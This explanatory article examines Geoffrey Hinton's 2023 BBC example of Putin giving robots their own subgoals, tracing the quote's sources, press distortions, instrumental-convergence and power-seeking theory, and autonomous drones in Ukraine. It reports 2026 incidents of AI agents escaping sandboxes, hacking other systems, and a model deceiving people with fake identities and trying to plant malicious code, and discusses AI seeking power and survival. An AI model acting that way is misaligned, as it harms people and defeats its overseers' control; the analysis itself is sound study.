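# Geoffrey Hinton's BBC example of Putin giving robots their own subgoals

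## What Hinton said, and to whom

On 1 May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, gave the BBC an example of how artificial intelligence might go badly wrong. He asked the interviewer to imagine a leader like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate aim adopted because it helps to reach a larger goal. Hinton warned that one such subgoal might eventually be to get more power. The example takes up two sentences of a news article. It combines two dangers that writers on AI often treat separately. One is misuse, which is harm caused by someone directing an AI system towards a harmful end. The other is loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it.

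Hinton, a British-Canadian researcher born in 1947, has spent most of his career on neural networks, mathematical models that roughly imitate the brain and learn from examples. In 1986 he published a paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams that popularised backpropagation, a method of training these networks. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition, and Google bought their company for $44 million the next year. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. His resignation made headlines because chatbots such as ChatGPT grew out of this work and he now said he regretted it. The timing also mattered, because in March 2023 Bengio, Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most advanced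 systems. Hinton had not signed, as Prakash (2023) pointed out in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, but he was a senior figure at one of the leading companies and was leaving in order to speak. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted his explanation from Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google".

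### The question and the answer

The example began with a phrase from another interview. Cade Metz of the New York Times broke the news of Hinton's resignation on Monday 1 May, and Hinton told the Times that it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI. A bad actor here is a person, group or government that wants to use AI to harm others. Hinton named nobody in that line. The worries that Prakash picked out of the interview the same day were mostly near-term: fake text and images that would leave the average person unable to tell what is true, and machines that take over more than the drudgery in people's jobs.

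The BBC's interviewer asked Hinton to elaborate on the phrase. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he began by calling his example "just a kind of worst-case scenario" and then a "nightmare scenario", and he gave no probability. His next words, "You can imagine", keep the example hypothetical. He did not say in this answer that Russia had such robots or was planning to build them.

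Hinton then refers to "some bad actor like [Russian President Vladimir] Putin". Hinton said only "Putin", and the BBC added the words in brackets. Putin is just an example of a bad actor, and another ruler would have served as well. In the example, Putin gives robots "the ability to create their own sub-goals". He does not order them to seize anything, and Hinton, at least in print, did not mention what the robots are for. This omission matters because a subgoal only makes sense as a step towards some goal.

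The last step matters most for the argument but has the least evidence. The BBC reports that the scientist warned that this eventually might "create sub-goals like 'I need to ...". Only the words from "create" onward are quoted, so "eventually" and "might" are the reporter's, though they may well follow what Hinton said. "This" could refer to the robots, Putin's decision or AI in general. The article also doesn't explain why power would be among the subgoals, so readers who know the example only from this article have to take the step on trust or supply the reasoning themselves.

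The article next quotes Hinton on how digital minds differ from biological ones. Many copies of a system can run on the same weights (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns), and whatever one copy learns, the others can have at once. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them has learnt it. He was explaining how chatbots can know so much more than any one person, not why robots might seek power. The order of paragraphs in the article is a poor guide to the order of the conversation. An early version of the BBC's text, which survives in RNZ's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), lacks the passage about copies and puts his remark that chatbots are not yet more intelligent than people after his comments on GPT-4. The BBC's fuller version puts that remark before them, so somebody moved the quotations. The Putin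 passage is word for word the same in both versions, which is some reassurance about its wording but not about its context.

The BBC's online video of the interview could settle more about what Hinton said, but its page has only a short caption, and no public transcript seems to exist. The printed article is therefore the record, and anyone who quotes the example at greater length than the BBC did has added to it.

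Hinton's later account of that week helps explain why he answered a question about malicious people by talking about machines that acquire aims. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he recalled that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. He said he regarded misuse by bad actors as the more urgent danger, but had wanted to warn about superintelligent AI taking control because people did not seem to understand that risk. He was recalling this two and a half years later, so his account deserves some caution. It does fit his BBC answer, which began with the bad actor the interviewer had asked about and moved to power-seeking machines by the next sentence.

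### Which interview came first

Hinton gave several interviews within a few days, and news reports disagree about when he spoke to the BBC. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, an article for Fortune, dates the interview to Tuesday 2 May, but the BBC's own video page dates it to Monday. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, carried a copy of the BBC's story that refers to "a BBC interview on Monday" and includes the Putin example. The copy is timestamped 2:07 pm on 2 May in New Zealand, which was 3:07 am on Tuesday in London, so Monday is right unless Hinton spoke to the BBC in the early hours of Tuesday. Taylor's article appeared at lunchtime on Tuesday, London time, and she probably mistook the day the BBC's story was circulating for the day of the interview.

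Lazarus (2023), in the Spectator article *The godfather of AI*, describes meeting Hinton that same Monday, ten minutes after the Times announced his resignation. The BBC's question drew on the Times article, so the BBC conversation almost certainly came later. Putin also comes up in the Spectator conversation, but as a bad actor who spreads fake news, a much more ordinary kind of misuse than an army of robots.

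Hinton made his Putin remarks to MIT Technology Review first, then gave the BBC a shorter version. Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's reporter, met him four days before his resignation became public. The order of the interviews is easily mistaken because the magazine published its interview on 2 May, a day after Hinton spoke to the BBC.

| Interview or talk | When Hinton spoke | When it appeared | What he warned of |
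|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | March 2023 | 25 March | Putin using autonomous weapons; AI creating subgoals |
| MIT Technology Review | about 27 April | 2 May | "Putin or DeSantis" using AI in wars and elections; robots with subgoals |
| New York Times | by 1 May | 1 May | Bad actors, unnamed |
| Spectator | 1 May | issue of 6 May | Putin spreading fake news |
| BBC | 1 May | by the early hours of 2 May | Putin giving robots subgoals |
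| EmTech Digital conference | 3 May | public talk | Machines that outperform people, against humanity's interest |

Hinton had raised both parts of the example separately in an earlier CBS interview. He said Putin would use autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack) as soon as he had them, and he worried about AI systems that create subgoals. Five weeks later, he combined the two ideas in the BBC example. He continued his warnings on the Wednesday after his resignation, telling the EmTech Digital audience that he was "sounding the alarm", MIT Sloan reported.

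Hinton had earlier given MIT Technology Review a broader version of the example. According to Nguyen's Business Insider article, *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis'*, he introduced it as one way everything could go wrong, and said that many of the people who want these tools are "bad actors like Putin or DeSantis". Ron DeSantis was then the Republican governor of Florida, so the charge covered an elected American politician as well as the Russian president. Hinton also named two aims, "winning wars or manipulating electorates". He declined Business Insider's request to say more. The later BBC version mentions neither DeSantis nor elections, either because Hinton left them out or because the BBC cut them.

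In the earlier version, Putin also has a goal that the BBC's version leaves out: he is building robots to kill Ukrainians, so the subgoals are steps in a war. The two versions also differ on where the ability to form subgoals comes from. In Nguyen's summary, Hinton expects generative AI tools to gain it soon through technical progress. In the BBC's wording, somebody decides to grant it. The BBC's version is more comforting, because a government could refuse to grant the ability or other governments could try to forbid it, whereas an ability that arrived with the next generation of software would reach careful and careless users alike.

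### How the press changed the example

Most people met the example through articles about the BBC's article, and many of these kept only part of it. Taylor opens with a nightmare scenario in which "chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power" and mentions robots and Putin only further down, when quoting Hinton. Breitbart also replaced Hinton's robots with chatbots. The substitution is understandable, since chatbots were prominent in the news that spring and Hinton spent much of the interview on them, but it changes who is responsible. In Hinton's version a ruler causes the trouble by doing something reckless, whereas in Taylor's opening it starts with a consumer product, without anyone having to do anything wrong.

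Taylor also merges the two interviews. She writes that Hinton told the Times of his fear that a powerful system could fall into the wrong hands, and continues with "When asked to elaborate on this point", without saying who asked. A reader would conclude that the Times did, and that the Putin example comes from the Times interview. IFLScience covers the same material in about the same space and avoids the confusion by attributing the "bad actors" remark to the New York Times interview and the robot example to the BBC interview.

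IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google* goes further and cuts the Putin example. The article keeps the question about bad actors and the "nightmare scenario" preface, then skips to the passage about digital systems that share what they learn. Without the example, the nightmare appears to be that chatbots pool their knowledge, which is not what Hinton meant.

Other outlets instead left out the danger from the machines themselves. The Christian Science Monitor ran an Associated Press story, *Heed the warning signs*, under a headline in which the godfather of AI "cautions misuse of AI". The story mentions bad actors, citing the MIT Technology Review interview, and gives their aims as manipulating elections or instigating violence. It doesn't mention Putin or subgoals. Anyone who read only this story would have thought Hinton was worried about what people do with an obedient tool.

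Researchers picked up the example within weeks and kept both halves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey paper from June 2023, uses it to illustrate how someone might build power-seeking AI with malicious intent. In the paper, the bad actor gives ambitious goals to AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction) and supervises them too loosely, because unrestricted agents get more done. The paper says Hinton "speculated" that someone like Putin might do this. That is a fair reading, and it spells out a motive, but the paper adds the loose supervision. The BBC's wording mentions only the ability to create subgoals. Both the paper and Nguyen set the example beside Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The pairing makes the choice of Putin look better founded than it does in the BBC's article, where Hinton cites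 no statement or programme of Putin's.

Axios' *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes* (2023) quoted the New York Times line on 2 May, correctly credited but without any example, and it has circulated in that form ever since. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI* presented it as a comment on AI as a tool, good or bad depending on who wields it. The same article credits Hinton with a defence of intelligent weapons that does not trace back to him and seems at odds with his opposition to "robot soldiers", which it also mentions. When the BBC asked Hinton what he had meant by the line, he described a tool that might end up with aims its owner never gave it, though TechRadar's interpretation is a natural one for a reader who has only the line.

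## Subgoals, and why power might become one

Hinton explained the reasoning behind "I need to get more power" four days after the BBC interview, on the American programme PBS NewsHour. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, asked why an AI would want to manipulate people, and whether that would require some form of sentience. In the transcript that Bennett and Cuevas published, Hinton sets sentience aside and supposes that somebody gives an AI a goal and the ability to create subgoals. A person who wants to get to the airport creates a subgoal of getting a taxi. Reaching the airport is the goal, and the taxi matters only because it helps the person get there.

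A taxi helps with few goals besides travel. Hinton then said that an AI will notice "quite quickly" that one subgoal, "get more control, get more power", makes all its other goals easier. Money works this way for people because it is useful to almost anyone, so somebody who has no idea what they will need next year still has a reason to save. Similarly, a system that compares possible plans would find that more computing time, more money or wider permissions improve many of them. It would need some skill at predicting what works to find this out, but it would not need ambition or pride.

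Hinton has continued to make this argument. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, quotes him calling control "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals" and adding that nobody knows how to prevent an AI from wanting it. By August 2025 he was naming two such subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, as Fortune (2025) reported from a conference in Las Vegas. Survival follows from the same reasoning, because a system can't finish its task once it is switched off.

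### Electricity or control

Hinton used "power" to mean both energy and control within about a week. When he spoke to MIT Technology Review, he borrowed from biology, where getting more energy almost always helps. The robots might therefore decide to "reroute all the electricity to my chips", as quoted in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023). His other example was making more copies of yourself. At the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May, he talked about control instead. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports him saying that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", and that we are in trouble if machines get carried away with it.

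In the BBC's quotation, "power" could mean control or electricity. Control is more likely, since Hinton used "control" and "power" side by side on PBS that week, but the remark about electricity came from the interview in which he first described Putin's robots. The example is more alarming if he meant control. An engineer can probably deal with a robot that draws too much current by cutting its supply, but the problem is much worse if the robot can stop the engineer from reaching the switch. Seeking electricity could still lead to seeking control, because a system that needs electricity for its task has a reason to keep people from cutting it off.

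### Where the argument comes from

Researchers made this argument long before Hinton did. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm unless its designers take care. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources, and the last two are close to Hinton's two subgoals of 2025. The qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" makes each drive a default that designers might be able to remove, and Omohundro closed with suggestions for designing systems that lead to good outcomes.

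The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The same subgoals are useful for very different goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most adults file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very capable machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi, and more computers would still be useful to it.

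Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as subgoals. Power is not on the list, but he concludes that these subgoals together produce something like what Hinton fears, an agent with reason to gather unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate threats to itself. He had in mind a superintelligence with no serious rival and technology that let it expand with very little effort. Agents without such technology, he wrote, may often find that acquiring more resources is not worth the effort, and the same may hold for agents competing with others as strong as themselves. Robots in a war would have armed opponents and armed owners, so Hinton's example differs from the case for which Bostrom's argument is strongest.

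Whether a system does better by gaining control before starting its task depends on how much it loses by doing so. Suppose it has one task, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and it succeeds with probability 0.5. Gaining more control over its surroundings first raises the probability to 0.8, but uses time and energy or brings a penalty set by the designers. If the total loss is 0.1, gaining control first is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which beats 0.5. If the loss is 0.4, gaining control first is worth only 0.4, and the system does better to start the task directly. The break-even loss is 0.3, the amount by which control raises the probability of success.

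Seeking control can also be risky. If people who notice the attempt will shut the system down, and the task then fails, the attempt improves the chance of success only if the probability of being noticed is below 37.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Good monitoring therefore deters the attempt without changing the system's goal. A fixed penalty is less dependable. A penalty of 0.4 is enough here, but it would fail if control raised the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.95, and designers can't foresee every such situation.

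### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal argument into mathematics. It uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world made of separate states, in which an agent's action determines the probability of moving to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, from almost none near 0 to almost full weight near 1.

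They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they take many possible reward functions, work out the best that an agent could do from s under each, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s to begin with, because the agent had no control over it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay put or move next door and stay there, the extra option raises the power to 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

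The proof rests on symmetry. A simple example is a machine that will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, working in room A, or working in room B. If only the final state matters, and one state earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, there are three ways to place the reward. Being switched off is best in only one of them. With a thousand rooms, it would be best in one case out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus more, then swapping rewards turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, so a majority of reward functions can never favour the smaller set. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where moving left means death and every other direction keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions make it best not to go left, including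 ones unrelated to the game's real score.

This result gives Hinton valuable but limited support. It concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems that learn from experience are rarely optimal. It also assumes a finite world that the agent can observe fully, with symmetries that messy environments may lack. "Most" reward functions means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, each counted equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to less tidy cases, but they left that to later work. Their definition of seeking power includes keeping out of a dead end in Pac-Man, and they did not establish when a power-seeking policy takes power away from anyone else, which is the part of Hinton's example that frightens people.

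Even within the theory, the move that leads to more power is sometimes not the best one. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the first move is best only a third of the time. Power is an average over goals, so a state that is excellent for a few goals can score highly even though most goals favour a different move.

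### Two objections

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. People and other social animals compete for rank because evolution rewarded it. Machines did not evolve, so on this view people who expect them to seize power are projecting a human trait onto them.

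Hinton told the EmTech audience that evolution gave people goals they find hard to turn off, such as eating and avoiding injury, and he accepted that digital intelligences lack them. He worries that a machine given a goal will work out that control would help achieve it. Turner and colleagues, citing LeCun and Zador, address the objection that power-seeking would need a human-like instinct. They answer that the tendency in their theorem comes from the structure of the environment and involves no such instinct. That seems to me a good answer. *Don't Fear the Terminator* is still a useful corrective to Hinton's wording to the BBC, because "I need to get more power" sounds like a craving, and nothing in the argument supports one.

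In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the convergence is real but weaker than Bostrom claimed. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks what we could predict about her choices. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he draws her desires at random and finds that rationality alone biases her towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires she already has. Both biases could make a machine harder to correct, and the second is on Bostrom's list. But they fall far short of the near-certainty in Hinton's "very quickly", and a preference for predictable outcomes might equally keep a machine out of a risky struggle with its owners.

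One objection is that nobody will build Sia, because real AI systems don't have randomly chosen goals. Both Gallow's result and the theorem may therefore understate or overstate the tendency to seek power. Companies train AI systems to finish long and difficult tasks, which could favour systems that gather whatever they need along the way. But they also train them to respect limits, which works against that tendency. Finding out how strong it is in practice requires studying how real systems behave.

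### Does anyone have to give robots the ability?

In the BBC's wording, Putin could choose not to give robots the ability to create subgoals. Two days later, Hinton told EmTech that sooner or later someone would wire the ability in, then corrected himself, saying "they almost have that already". His explanation is garbled in the machine transcript, Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, but he seems to have said that some versions of ChatGPT called ChatGPT. Brown omits the "almost" and reports that some versions already had the ability.

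He was probably thinking of programs like AutoGPT, which attracted a lot of attention that spring. A user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT used one of OpenAI's language models to break it into tasks. The program then repeatedly carried out a task and fed the result back to the model, which revised the list. It often got stuck, but it wrote its own task list, which is all that creating subgoals requires. Its developers had needed only some ordinary code around an existing model.

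AI agents in 2026 routinely set their own subgoals. Someone who asks one to repair software does not tell it which files to read or which tests to run. Hinton's phrase "give robots the ability" is therefore out of date, at least for the software, because anyone who puts a current model in charge of a machine gets the planning along with it and would have to make an effort to restrict it. People still decide what the agent can access, such as accounts, money, networks or weapons. Without any means of acting, an agent could form the subgoal of getting more control but do little to pursue it.

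### What AI agents did in 2026

There is now some evidence about what agents do when an obstacle blocks their goal. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) describes disclosures by three companies in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic said that leading models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments for testing them, and hacked into other systems. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its agents had hacked into another organisation's systems. The same week, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, without anyone prompting it to.

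Hinton found the companies' incidents "somewhat scary" and expected smarter systems to have more complex intentions and be better able to escape control. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that the agents were amoral, did not know they were cheating and were "just trying to complete their goals". Goertzel meant to contrast them with evil machines, but this is also a fair description of what Hinton fears, because Hinton's argument does not depend on machines being evil. Goertzel's claim that the agents did not know they were cheating fits the model with the fake identities less well, because it is difficult to deceive people that way by accident.

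These incidents support the first half of Hinton's argument well. Agents do form subgoals that nobody gave them, and some of those subgoals involve access that nobody meant them to have. Support for the second half is much weaker. An agent that gets past a barrier to finish a test has gained some control, but it may have no more reason to keep it than a traveller has to keep a taxi after reaching the airport. That differs from a lasting pursuit of power, in which a system keeps gathering control whatever its current task is.

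One could lead to the other if the benefits carry over from one task to the next. In the calculation above, getting control was not worthwhile for a single task, because it took away 0.4 and added only 0.3. If the system faces two such tasks and has to get control only once, control adds 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 lost. With ten tasks it adds 3. Turner and colleagues' results also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. In their simplest example, an agent that cares only about the next step has no tendency to prefer the side with more options, whereas their result about avoiding shutdown concerns agents that care about average reward over an unlimited future.

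A modest goal is not a complete safeguard either. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. It would stop if checking had any real downside, or if a rule ended the job once the paperclips existed. On PBS, Hinton assumed something closer to the ten tasks than to the 32 paperclips, because he described control as a help with "all the other goals" that people had given the machine. An agent has much more reason to collect accounts and permissions if it keeps them from job to job than if it loses them at the start of each new one.

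## Would a government at war give robots this freedom?

A few days before the BBC's article, Hinton told MIT Technology Review why he thought a ruler would let robots set their own subgoals. The BBC's article doesn't include his reason. In the passage Nguyen quotes, Hinton said Putin "wouldn't hesitate" to make hyper-intelligent robots for killing Ukrainians, and that anyone who wants such robots to be good at it won't want to "micromanage them", so the robots have to work out for themselves how to do it.

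A general who sets an objective and leaves the details to people on the spot will usually beat one who insists on approving every squad's moves, and Hinton expected the same of machines. Because the argument is about effectiveness, it does not depend on Putin's character and would apply equally to a government defending itself.

Hinton gave a clearer opinion of Putin in his March 2023 CBS interview, where he said that if Putin had autonomous lethal weapons "he'd use them right away". This prediction about Putin's willingness has held up well, but it concerns weapons that select their own targets, which a weapon can do without making plans.

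Hinton returned to the subject in July 2025 on *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, an episode of the international affairs podcast One Decision. He said that anyone who made a "battle robot" would want to give it goals like "don't get wiped out", and something like the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, so that it would run away from a bigger robot. In this example, the designers deliberately give the robot a survival goal, so it does not have to discover that staying alive is useful. If they failed to make it distinguish enemy fire from an order to shut down, it might resist both. The example suits an expensive machine that is supposed to come back. Most of the drones in the news from Ukraine blow themselves up, so they need to survive only until they reach their targets.

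### Four degrees of freedom

According to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the United Nations has no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the US Department of Defense defines one only by its ability to select and attack targets without an operator. That definition covers both a drone that recognises fuel tanks and a robot that attacks its owner, so it is too broad for judging Hinton's example.

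| What the machine does by itself | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steers to a target | Which target to hit | Russia's Lancet-3 drone |
| Chooses the target | Where to send the weapon and what kinds of object it may attack | Russia's V2U drone |
| Plans the mission | The objective and the limits | No known weapon, though software helps human planners |
| Sets new subgoals outside the mission | Only the original goal | No known weapon |

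The BBC example describes only the freedom in the last row. A drone that planned its own mission would also have subgoals, such as waiting for darkness or flying round an air-defence battery, but these are parts of the job. Getting more power goes beyond the job, since a robot with that subgoal might take over a supply depot or another unit's communications because they would help with later tasks.

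### What Russian drones do by themselves

The Lancet-3 is a drone that dives onto its target and explodes. Russia introduced it with machine vision in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. A person picks the target, and the drone can keep homing in on it if jamming cuts the radio link. In June 2025 the institute judged that drones of this kind could not yet tell targets apart without human help.

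Russia has since probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, according to Bondar's (2026) report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no parts that would let an operator control the drone. On the battlefield, V2Us have flown where communications don't work, selected targets and used visual markings to coordinate as a group.

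The best-documented case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise the findings. Operators programmed a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, to fly to a petrol station. As it approached, it was supposed to pick its own final target, probably propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

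The Molniyas carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group gave off radio signals, so investigators had reason to think nobody was steering them. But a drone without a pilot might be following a fixed route to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The evidence that a drone chose its target comes from its computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. The data on it was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. However, only Ukraine's experts have described the code, and the wreckage in the Times's photographs comes from other drones in the attacks. The case for autonomous targeting is good, but most of it depends on evidence from one side in the war.

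The evidence is weaker for the claim that Russia's Shahed MS001 drone finds targets on its own. According to Tom's Hardware, it comes from a LinkedIn post by a Ukrainian major general. He was also complaining about slow Ukrainian procurement, which gave him a reason to make the Russian drone sound formidable.

Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guide themselves, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. The hardware includes the Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, and Chinese equivalents that cost about $100. Recognising a fuel tank takes little computing power, but neither a Raspberry Pi nor a Jetson could run a leading AI model, so these drones are far less capable than Hinton's hyper-intelligent robots.

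### Ukraine and other countries

Russia may not have been first. In June 2026 the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that drones had attacked Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no operator involved. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places the test about two years earlier but also during the 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive, so the date is uncertain. The account also comes from the system's own developer.

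Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and Small Wars Journal describes the attack as a one-off test. Kokhanovskyi thinks the rules should change. They may already be weakening. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

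There is less evidence about ground robots. Ukraine uses AI in automated turrets, according to Kostenko (2026), who cites the country's air force in a Ukrainian-language article for DSnews. Fedorov has spoken of a "robotized front line", but in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* he describes weapons that attack independently as part of the next stage of development.

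On the podcast, Hinton named Britain, the United States, Russia, China and Israel as countries developing autonomous lethal weapons, so his example of Putin can mislead readers into thinking that only authoritarian governments pursue them. Ukraine, a democracy fighting off an invasion, has tested such weapons despite having rules against them.

### How far planning has gone

Kostenko reports that Russia uses AI to plan drone routes as well as to recognise targets. Ukraine uses software from the American company Palantir to analyse and plan long-range strikes inside Russia, according to The Insider. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

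None of this amounts to a weapon that plans its own mission. Bondar has written that nobody in the war in Ukraine yet has weapons that can pursue goals with little or no supervision "in complex and unpredictable environments". This is consistent with her finding about the V2U because she is applying a much more demanding standard here. The V2U can pick a target, but nothing suggests that a commander could tell it to cut a supply line and leave it to work out how.

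The nearest thing to Hinton's robots may be AI agents that exist only as software. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the American AI company Anthropic that Russian operators are handing entire espionage and weapons workflows over to such agents. They usually have network access, which they can use to pursue the subgoals they set, whereas a drone without an antenna can control only its own motors and warhead.

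### Would a ruler take the risk?

Putin has shown a public interest in AI since at least 2017, when he made his remark to students about ruling the world. His decree of 7 May 2024 named AI, unmanned systems and autonomous vehicles as critical to Russia's technological leadership. Russia's national AI strategy, updated that February, is more modest than the 2017 remark. It names the United States and China as the leading powers, and it would raise Russia's computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030, which is small by the standards of the leading AI companies. Bondar finds that Russia aims mainly to apply models developed elsewhere, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

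These documents show that Putin wants AI, including for weapons, but not that he would let machines choose their own aims. He hopes to rule through AI, so he has good reason to keep it obedient. His government is tightening its control of the technology at home. Bondar describes a new National AI Headquarters above the ministries, a commission under the president and certification of "trusted" technologies.

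Autocrats also have to worry about their own armed forces. In June 2023, less than two months after Hinton's interviews, the Wagner mercenaries who had fought for Russia in Ukraine marched towards Moscow. Any ruler who remembers that would hesitate to deploy an army of robots with their own aims. But Putin had let Wagner grow because it was useful, so the mutiny is also evidence that he will risk his control when the war seems to require it.

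Jamming is the most immediate pressure of this kind. According to dev.ua, Ukrainian forces could not jam or take over the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia because the drones had no radio link. Without that link, Russia could not call them back either. It gave up that control deliberately, over a city, with a system that Ukraine says it had been testing there only since May. The risk to Russia was limited because a Molniya's flight is short and ends in an explosion. Leaving a robot in the field for months with no link to its owners would be much riskier.

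Hinton puts more weight on speed. He told One Decision that swarms of drones would coordinate among themselves and that "you don't have time for people to be involved in kill decisions". This is convincing for shooting down incoming drones, but much less so for attacking a petrol station, which doesn't move and so leaves time for a person to decide. Even in air defence, the battery of 64 interceptor drones that Kokhanovskyi is building still needs a human for the last step.

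Competition could make governments less cautious. Fedorov expects that only armies with cheap, intelligent, mass-produced weapons will survive, and that autonomous drones will eventually fight each other. Once one side stops waiting for human approval, the other will react more slowly if it still waits. A government that would prefer to keep people in charge may then decide it has to let its weapons act without approval.

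Jamming, speed and competition explain why governments let weapons choose targets, and may well lead governments to let them plan missions too. But these pressures give nobody a reason to want subgoals outside the mission, since a robot that leaves the battle to gather power is a worse weapon. If Putin has to allow such subgoals knowingly, Hinton's argument about micromanagement is not enough to support the BBC example.

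Hinton's example is more plausible if the government gives robots this freedom by accident. Someone who tells a capable machine to win, without saying how, has to foresee and forbid every method they would object to. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 show how easily developers miss one. A ruler who would never approve a power-seeking robot might still approve a very good mission planner and later find out that it seeks power.

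### The talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument by the middle of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

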